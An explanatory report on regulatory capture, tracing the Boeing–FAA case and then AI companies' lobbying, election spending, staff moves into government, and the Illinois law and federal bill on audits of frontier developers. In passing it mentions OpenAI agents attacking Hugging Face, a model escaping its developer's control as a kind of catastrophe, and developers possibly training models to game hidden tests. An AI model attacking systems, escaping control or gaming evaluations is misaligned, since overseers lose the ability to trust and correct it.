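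The companies may have lobbied lawfully and been right. Wei and colleagues emphasise that industry participation can be desirable because officials need technical knowledge. If the companies showed that the proposal would expose dangerous information, and suggested a safer check that was equally good, their lobbying benefited the public. Lawful lobbying can still lead to capture, though, because capture depends on whom the policy serves and why.

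Or the officials may have agreed with the companies all along. Their earlier writing might show this, and so would a record of seriously consulting the industry's critics. Carpenter and Moss count shared beliefs as capture only if companies deliberately encouraged those beliefs for their own benefit and the resulting policy harms the public.

The authority may also have lacked the staff to run the scheme. If so, it would probably neglect rules the industry likes as well as those the industry dislikes, and might revive the proposal once it could hire more people. But capture can also cause a staff shortage, if companies lobby to keep the authority's budget small.

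Finally, elected politicians may have ordered the change. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation that voters have endorsed through elections is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that an agency starts by itself. It can still be capture, however, because an industry can also capture a legislature. State lawmakers set most of the truck weight limits that Stigler studied. A policy that a party openly campaigned on is therefore less suspicious than a clause that a company drafted and a legislator quietly added to a long bill.

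Several of these explanations can be true of the same decision, which is why real cases are rarely as clear as this one.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes. Boeing engineers checked the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

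The public interest is unusually easy to state here, since Congress made the FAA responsible for safety and nobody wants one faulty sensor to bring down an airliner. The FAA's decisions about MCAS clearly fell short of that standard. For example, it let Boeing leave the software out of the pilots' manual, which helped Boeing sell the MAX as a plane that pilots of older 737s could fly without expensive simulator training. It is harder to determine why the FAA agreed.

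Some facts suggest that the FAA lacked capacity. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with certification duties. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress had also allowed the FAA to delegate such work for decades, so the system resulted partly from political direction.

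Other facts suggest deception. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022. In Laffont and Tirole's model this would not be capture, because the officials had no knowledge to hide. Wei and colleagues, however, say an industry can capture policy by misleading officials. Carpenter and Moss require evidence of action by the company, and the deception is good evidence of that, although one episode doesn't show a repeated pattern.

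The best evidence of capture comes from decisions where the FAA had the necessary knowledge. In its final report, from September 2020, the House transportation committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request. On the MAX, specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. A lack of staff can't explain this, because the specialists had already done the work. Boeing might still have been right about the cables, which played no part in the crashes, so whether the decision shows capture depends on the managers' motives and the quality of their reasons.

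In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. They depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, so they were in an even weaker position than an outside auditor whose client pays the fee.

There is a reasonable case that Boeing had too much influence over the FAA, but deception and lack of capacity are better-supported explanations for the agency's failure to catch MCAS. These weaknesses probably reinforced each other, because an agency that can't examine a design itself has to trust the company that made it. More staff would have helped the FAA examine designs, but wouldn't have stopped managers from overruling staff, as they had already done.

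### A rule that both industry and the public want

An industry's support for a rule can look suspicious even when the rule is good. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration limited cotton dust in textile mills because the dust damages workers' lungs. The industry fought the rule up to the Supreme Court and lost in 1981. Once the large firms had installed the equipment needed to comply, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suggested in 1992 that they now valued the rule because new competitors would have to bear the same costs.

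That may well have been true, but it doesn't make the rule a case of capture. The rule moved policy towards protecting workers' lungs, which is plausibly in the public interest. The industry also opposed the rule when the agency made it, so it can't have intended the rule as a barrier. Carpenter and Moss add that the rule could have survived because the public supported it or because American laws are hard to change. It would have been capture if large mills had later persuaded the agency to add an expensive requirement that did nothing for workers' health.

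Useful rules can still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises this argument from Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, using drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms as examples. Both were meant to protect the public, but large firms can bear compliance costs more easily than small ones, and many smaller banks have disappeared.

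Mandatory audits of AI companies would raise the same problem. A million-dollar audit is a minor expense for the largest developers, but it might use up much of a start-up's budget. A large developer that supports such a law may want to burden its rivals, reduce a real danger, or both, so its support alone doesn't show whether the law is a product of capture. Better evidence would be whether the law exempts small companies whose models pose little risk, and who argued against exempting them.

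### Whether a charge of capture can be refuted

A common objection is that "capture" can explain almost any decision a regulator makes. Critics can say that an authority tightened its rules because big companies wanted to shut out rivals, or relaxed them because companies wanted to avoid costs. Almost every regulation benefits someone, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. Stigler encouraged such searches by arguing that the intended effects of a policy should be inferred from its actual effects.

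Accusations of capture are also politically convenient. Companies make them too, and Wei and colleagues question whether some of these complaints are sincere, because they seem to serve the companies' own interests. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?* calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea".

Carpenter and Moss's test answers much of this well because a claim of capture can fail any part of it. The cotton dust rule fails the second part, and Olney's letter leaves the second and third unproven. Inefficiency doesn't prove capture either, since a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits may simply be a mistake, as ProMarket points out. When two people disagree about a case, the test can also show whether they disagree about the facts or about what the public interest is.

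The test can't settle a disagreement about the public interest, however. Someone who cares most about preventing catastrophes and someone who cares most about open competition could accept the same facts about an AI law and still reach opposite conclusions. The test also favours companies that leave few records. Much of what we know about Boeing's intentions comes from internal messages that became public only because of investigations, and most industries never face investigations like those. A charge of capture may therefore be true even if it fails the test for lack of evidence, but the people making it should call it a suspicion until they have more evidence.

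## Evidence of industry influence over AI regulators

AI companies clearly influence policy, but it is much harder to show that they have captured it. Until recently, there were few binding AI rules to weaken and few regulators to win over. Most of the evidence is therefore about how companies try to influence officials, with little about what they gained.

### What policy experts say

Wei and colleagues carried out what seems to be the first systematic study of capture in AI policy. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

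| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose America the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, which also need the companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about models and training data |
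| Status | 7 | Presenting engineers who build AI as the only real experts |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Companies can set the agenda without private lobbying. If a company publishes its own safety rules and legislators use them as the model for a law, the company has already chosen much of what the law will cover. Some experts thought Anthropic's first safety framework and the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 had this effect. Wei and colleagues add that this kind of influence isn't always harmful, since self-regulation can be useful. A former congressional staffer also said that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else involved.

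Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers hadn't yet made enough money from their products to bother, which is a weaker argument now. The other said legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

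The numbers in the table show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random, and showing the experts a list may have prompted some of their answers. An expert who sees a bill get weaker after a company lobbies can't know what legislators would have done without the lobbying. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their study that it had been.

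Interviews are still useful because so much lobbying is private. Citing press coverage, Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company's public endorsement of a law is therefore weak evidence of what it asked legislators for.

### A count of tactics in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are far more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms that could enable capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. They had collected 25 of the articles while discussing the subject. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

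Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This left 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' behaviour, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

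The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles they collected themselves but in only 3% of the Reuters stories. For the "revolving door", meaning moves between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. Many of the mechanisms also aren't capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company that ignores copyright law, exaggerates what its product can do or complains about unfair rules may be behaving badly without steering any regulator.

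Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether these tactics changed any regulation. The 249 instances are best read as leads to investigate. Ten of them involve prominent people moving between government and industry, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, officials owned part of a company while in office. Investigating whether the official's decisions changed in each of these cases would reveal more about capture than a larger count would.

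### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying records are firmer evidence because American companies have to file them. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each sum was a record for the company. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), and Infobae attributes the difference between it and the three companies' total to different accounting methods. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) points out that the spending increased as the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation.

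Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI developers, but the developers are catching up. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

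The filings list the topics the companies lobbied on but not what they wanted. OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. It may have asked for stricter tests or looser ones. Antitrust protection could help developers warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also help them agree on safety standards that suit them all.

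### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of differing state laws. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future's biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Public First wants stricter rules, and its funders include Anthropic and Dario Amodei.

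The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, written shortly after the November elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary in New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

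CNBC's count, based on federal filings up to October 20, is lower, with about $34 million spent for lighter rules and $39 million for stronger safeguards, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. By either count, the supporters of stricter rules spent more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is wrong for these two networks.

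Win rates overstate what the spending achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost narrowly even though his side spent almost twice as much as the opposing side. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

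Public opinion probably limited what the donors could get. In Stigler's theory, a small industry beats the public because most people have no reason to pay attention. But by election day, two-thirds of voters told pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. The AI super PACs put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. Leading the Future said instead that money achieves more in primaries, according to a TechCrunch article relayed by UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

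Access to legislators may still help to stop laws. NDTV Profit points out that a federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, so blocking one is much easier than passing one. If Congress does nothing about AI, Leading the Future's donors will have got much of what they wanted. But Congress often fails to act even when nobody has lobbied against action, so inaction alone wouldn't prove that the donations worked.

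Outsiders also can't see where all the money came from. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed over $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

### Moves between laboratories and government

Several senior people have worked both for AI developers and for the government institutes that test their models. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. In Britain, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI.

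Like auditors who used to work at AI companies, these people bring expertise that the institutes need, but they may be too lenient with old colleagues or future employers. We can't tell from a handful of well-known careers whether this has happened. We would need to compare how the institutes treat different companies' models, but much of their work is confidential.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much industry influence matters. Some didn't consider it a major problem in early 2024. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts had ties to the industry. Another expected more officials to leave for industry once there were rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Companies have also helped pay for technical staff in Congress, and a former staffer said such expertise makes the most extreme kinds of regulation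 less likely. That might be because the staff are biased, or because they know which proposals wouldn't work.

The clearest case is in Europe, where Cédric O, a former French minister who had criticised the technology industry, joined the AI developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. This is good evidence that a company used a former official to seek a favour, but it isn't evidence of how he behaved in office.

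### Two opposite charges

Critics accuse AI companies of two opposite kinds of capture. Birhane and colleagues, along with most of Wei and colleagues' experts, worry about the first kind, in which companies weaken, delay or get to write the rules. Birhane and colleagues cite an account of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which successive drafts, written with industry participation, grew weaker until protections for human rights were optional.

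In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Some advocates of open-weight models have long made similar accusations against the leading laboratories. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

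Amodei responded to Sacks's criticism by saying that Anthropic had supported a California law that exempted smaller companies, and that it had no reason to hurt start-ups because many of them were its customers. Some of the accusers have interests too, though their accusations may still be true. Sacks came from venture capital, and Wei and colleagues' examples of possibly self-serving accusations include statements by Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta.

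If AI companies mainly want weak rules, they are likely to oppose binding laws, prefer voluntary agreements, and try to get requirements removed from draft rules. If the leading AI labs mainly want to burden their rivals, they are likely to support expensive requirements, oppose exemptions for small or open developers, and exaggerate the dangers of AI.

| Fact | Do companies want weak rules? | Do leaders want to burden rivals? |
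|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future campaigned for light federal rules | Fits | Fits badly |
| Public First campaigned for stricter rules with Anthropic's money | Fits badly | Fits, but so does sincere concern |
| OpenAI and Anthropic backed state audit laws | Fits if they headed off stronger laws | Fits if smaller rivals bear much of the cost |
| Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on audits | Fits | Fits badly, since it doesn't bind rivals |
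| OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face | Doesn't help either way | Makes the dangers harder to dismiss as invented |

AI companies want different things, so no single accusation applies to the whole industry. OpenAI alone is hard to classify because it backed audit laws while its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a group that opposes state regulation. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

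A law can be too weak to make the leading AI companies safer and still burden their competitors. A former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then avoid new costs, while competitors would have to spend money to catch up.

### The audit laws of California and Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the audit laws of California and Illinois does not by itself show capture. If the public interest is defined as reducing severe risks without needlessly excluding competitors, then requiring outside audits, even imperfect ones, helps with reducing risks. To show capture, a critic would have to show that the companies got legislators to adopt a weaker law than they otherwise would have, or one that needlessly burdens small developers.

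There is some reason to suspect the first. In 2024 OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI may have changed its mind about audits, or it may have accepted them once the terms were easier. Comparing the amendments it requested with the final texts would help show which. Amodei's defence of exemptions for small companies is some evidence against the second, although he was talking about a different law.

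The companies' intentions are also unclear. The experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought some companies sincerely want to protect public safety, while others support regulation to gain a political advantage over rivals. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting the successful congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and a later California AI law. He had already written those bills, so the donation is more likely to reflect agreement than to have caused it. But other legislators will have noticed that writing such bills can attract money, and may have learned from Bores's defeat that it can also attract opposition.

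So this case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture on the available evidence. The companies acted to support the laws, but nobody has shown that the laws moved policy away from the public interest or that the companies intended them to.

### The unpublished review framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order forbids officials from using the process to create a mandatory licence, and the head of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include major AI developers, welcomed the order, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). MeriTalk noted that the order was narrower than a draft the administration had reportedly shelved. Less than two weeks before signing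 the order, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

The administration finished the detailed framework by its August 1 deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* states that the leading developers hadn't seen the details before this meeting, which is compatible with Axios's report if the final version differed from the draft. Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*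 (2026) reports that uninvited companies still didn't know what the framework contained. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three leading developers, and that it didn't have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. The order classifies the threshold at which a model qualifies for review and the tests of cyber abilities, which developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail. But that doesn't explain why the public can't read the confidentiality rules or learn which "trusted partners" will get early access to models.

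Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the AI review framework. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

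A reasonable definition of the public interest here is early warning of dangerous models, under rules that outsiders can check. Keeping the framework secret falls short of this, and the order became weaker than the draft. But the reports attribute the postponement to Trump's own views on competition, and anyone alleging capture has to rule out innocent explanations such as an elected president's preference. The companies commented on the draft, but outsiders don't know what they asked for or whether officials agreed. There is also no public evidence that the companies wanted the framework kept secret.

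Open-source models are exempt from review, according to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which cites Axios. If that is right, only developers of closed models do the extra work, which further weakens the charge that leading companies want to burden rivals. The large companies could still benefit from closer relationships with officials, and customers might prefer models that the government has reviewed. Small developers also have to decide whether to join a process whose rules they haven't seen.

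This case is more suspicious than that of the state laws because the largest companies had access that nearly everyone else lacked, but it doesn't prove capture. The government could publish the draft, the companies' comments and the final text with the classified parts removed, which would probably show who was right.

### Pressure from the government

The government also puts pressure on AI companies. Infobae reports that the FTC has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. The attack on Hugging Face gave the FTC good reason to investigate. But Ferguson, who opened the investigation, is also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force and has criticized companies that use safety concerns to lobby for new rules. A company that wants stricter laws may speak more cautiously when such an official can demand its documents, even if he doesn't intend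 that effect. Companies have some reason to fear retaliation, since the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models.

Pressure from officials can also serve the public. On December 3, members of the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, so the companies may keep to these dates mainly to stay on good terms with the White House.

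AI companies could be less candid because they don't want to embarrass the officials who supervise them. The White House stated that the companies had joined it in reaffirming the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The companies' experts may believe this, but outsiders can't tell, because a company that disagreed would have had a strong reason not to say so.

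Government testers depend on the administration even more than the companies do. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to King & Spalding (2026), the White House said in 2026 that it was not conducting oversight of AI models because this would chill free speech and innovation. Testers may hesitate to publicise a serious problem if their superiors have said they don't want to oversee models at all. This political pressure could make the government's findings as unreliable as regulatory capture would, though it only counts as capture if the industry is behind it.

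## Laws and agreements that require audits of AI companies

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, though none are due until 2028. A bill in Congress would require more and might stop the Illinois audits before they begin. California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Several companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor, and the European Union has a code of practice under which developers let outsiders test their models. The EU also requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms, and these are further along than any audits of AI companies.

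Some of these measures rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord | EU code for AI models | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
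| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Nobody has to be audited | Companies that signed | Signatories whose models pose systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
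| Compliance or adequacy | Compliance | Compliance, plus a review of internal controls | Adequacy | Mainly compliance with state law | Left open | Neither: tests of models | Compliance, including whether some measures are effective |
| Who chooses and pays | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Audited company | Company | Developer | Platform |
| Conflict rules and supervision | No financial interest in the developer | No financial interest either way; no licence | Commerce Department licenses IVOs and sets conflict rules | State agency registers auditors and designates IVOs | None stated | Independent, qualified evaluators | Limits on consulting and on length of service |
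| Access and reports | Redacted report to the public and two state offices | All records reasonably needed; redacted report public | All records reasonably needed; full report to Commerce Department | No right of access; report to the audited company | Report to a board committee | Results to the EU's AI Office | Data and premises; full report to regulators |
| Penalties and liability | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same for developers; IVOs almost immune from lawsuits | Auditors can lose their registration | None | Fines under the AI Act | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
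| Force and date | Law; audits from January 2028 | Bill; a year after enactment | Bill; a year after the first suitable IVO gets a licence | Law; IVO criteria by January 2028, registry by January 2029 | Voluntary; auditor by December 31, 2026 | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties | Law; first reports in 2024 |

### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the third state law of its kind, after California's and New York's (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The three laws are very similar except for the audit, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

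In California and New York, officials mostly have to rely on a developer's own statements that its staff follow its safety framework. In Illinois, an outside auditor will check this every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The audit only covers compliance with the framework, though, so a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass.

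Illinois' audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. In the first year, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments.

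According to Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends the report to the emergency agency and the state's Attorney General. The law's usefulness will depend partly on those redactions. If a company redacts the description of a faulty filter as a trade secret, an official who has only the redacted copy can't judge whether the redaction was justified. The official would need the original, through either a right to see it or a demand for documents in an investigation.

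Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, a first fine for skipping an audit might be no larger than the cost of a good audit. A developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

Illinois also bars its cities and counties from regulating AI (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so Chicago couldn't add its own adequacy assessment.

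### The federal bill's yearly audit

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its audit rules are much more detailed than those in the other American measures, so it is worth examining even if it never passes in this form.

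The bill covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI development but had almost no revenue would therefore not have to be audited, however capable its models were.

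A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, the sensible response would be to lower that threshold, which only Congress could do.

Each large developer would hire an independent third party every year to determine whether it had substantially complied with its published safety framework. The developer and auditor couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor wouldn't need a licence, but would need experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in such specialists.

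The auditor's report would explain any material deviations from the framework and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. This goes a little beyond compliance, because an auditor could report that the company kept its rules this year but has such weak procedures that it may break them next year. The report would also name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

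The Under Secretary would issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the law's enactment, so a developer couldn't pass with just any framework. How much this helps would depend on those regulations. The bill itself mostly requires a developer to describe its processes, such as how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release a model, and a developer could accurately describe a weak process.

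Auditors would have access to all the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The developer could make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. This protects secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to show another auditor how it reached its conclusion.

The rules on who sees the full audit report are confusing, though Congress could fix this with one sentence. One clause requires the developer to publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General. Another gives both officials access to the report on request, also with redactions. But a third requires a developer that redacts any part of a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, these clauses seem to give the full text to the Under Secretary but not to the Attorney General, who would have to take violations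 to court.

### Adequacy assessments by licensed organisations

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an IVO to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, both for released models and for those used only internally. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the duties as cumulative, so these companies would still need the yearly compliance audit.

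An IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks warranted it. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, whereas Anthropic read METR's reviews of its sabotage reports before anyone else did. Under the bill, a developer would have no formal preview in which to argue for softer conclusions before officials saw them, but the bill doesn't forbid the developer and the IVO from discussing findings while the IVO is still working.

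Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a developer's filters are too weak. The developer has until March 15 to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. The redactions must be reasonably necessary, and the Under Secretary can examine the full text if another official thinks the redactions go too far.

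If new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the bill requires the IVO to file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings.

A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or misrepresenting facts in its response to the report. But the bill sets no fine for having inadequate safeguards or ignoring the IVO's advice. A developer could truthfully report that it intends to do nothing, and the IVO could only call this inadequate. The Under Secretary's regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances. Without such a requirement or an imminent danger, the main pressure on the developer would come from publicity.

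### How much risk would be acceptable

The bill's standard for adequacy assessments is risk mitigation that is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One simple way to apply this is to compare averages:

**anticipated benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm**

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed materially, for instance by giving weapons help that isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Harms that build up through millions of small interactions, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, don't count.

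The table uses invented numbers, in which a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm.

| Situation | Anticipated benefits | Chance of catastrophe | Average harm | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The IVO accepts the developer's estimate | $20 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | Yes |
| The chance is really higher | $20 billion | 1 in 300 | $33 billion | No |
| The model is also twice as useful | $40 billion | 1 in 300 | $33 billion | Yes |
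| The developer adds a good safeguard | $20 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes |

If the benefits are $20 billion, the threshold is a 1 in 500 chance. No existing test of a frontier model can reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 300, so two honest IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions.

The standard also might not require cheap improvements. In the example, the good safeguard cuts the average harm by $9 billion, so it would be worth adding if it cost $100 million. But the model was already acceptable without it, so an IVO following this simple reading would have no reason to demand it. A stricter rule would require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

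The bill doesn't specify what baseline to measure the benefits against, either. A new model might bring $20 billion of benefits in total but only $1 billion more than the model it replaces. The second figure seems better for deciding whether to release the new model, since users could keep the old one. The choice of figure could change the decision, because a 1-in-1,000 risk would be far too high for $1 billion of benefits. A release could also be unfair, because most of the benefits may go to the developer and its customers, while the victims of a catastrophe could be people who never used the model.

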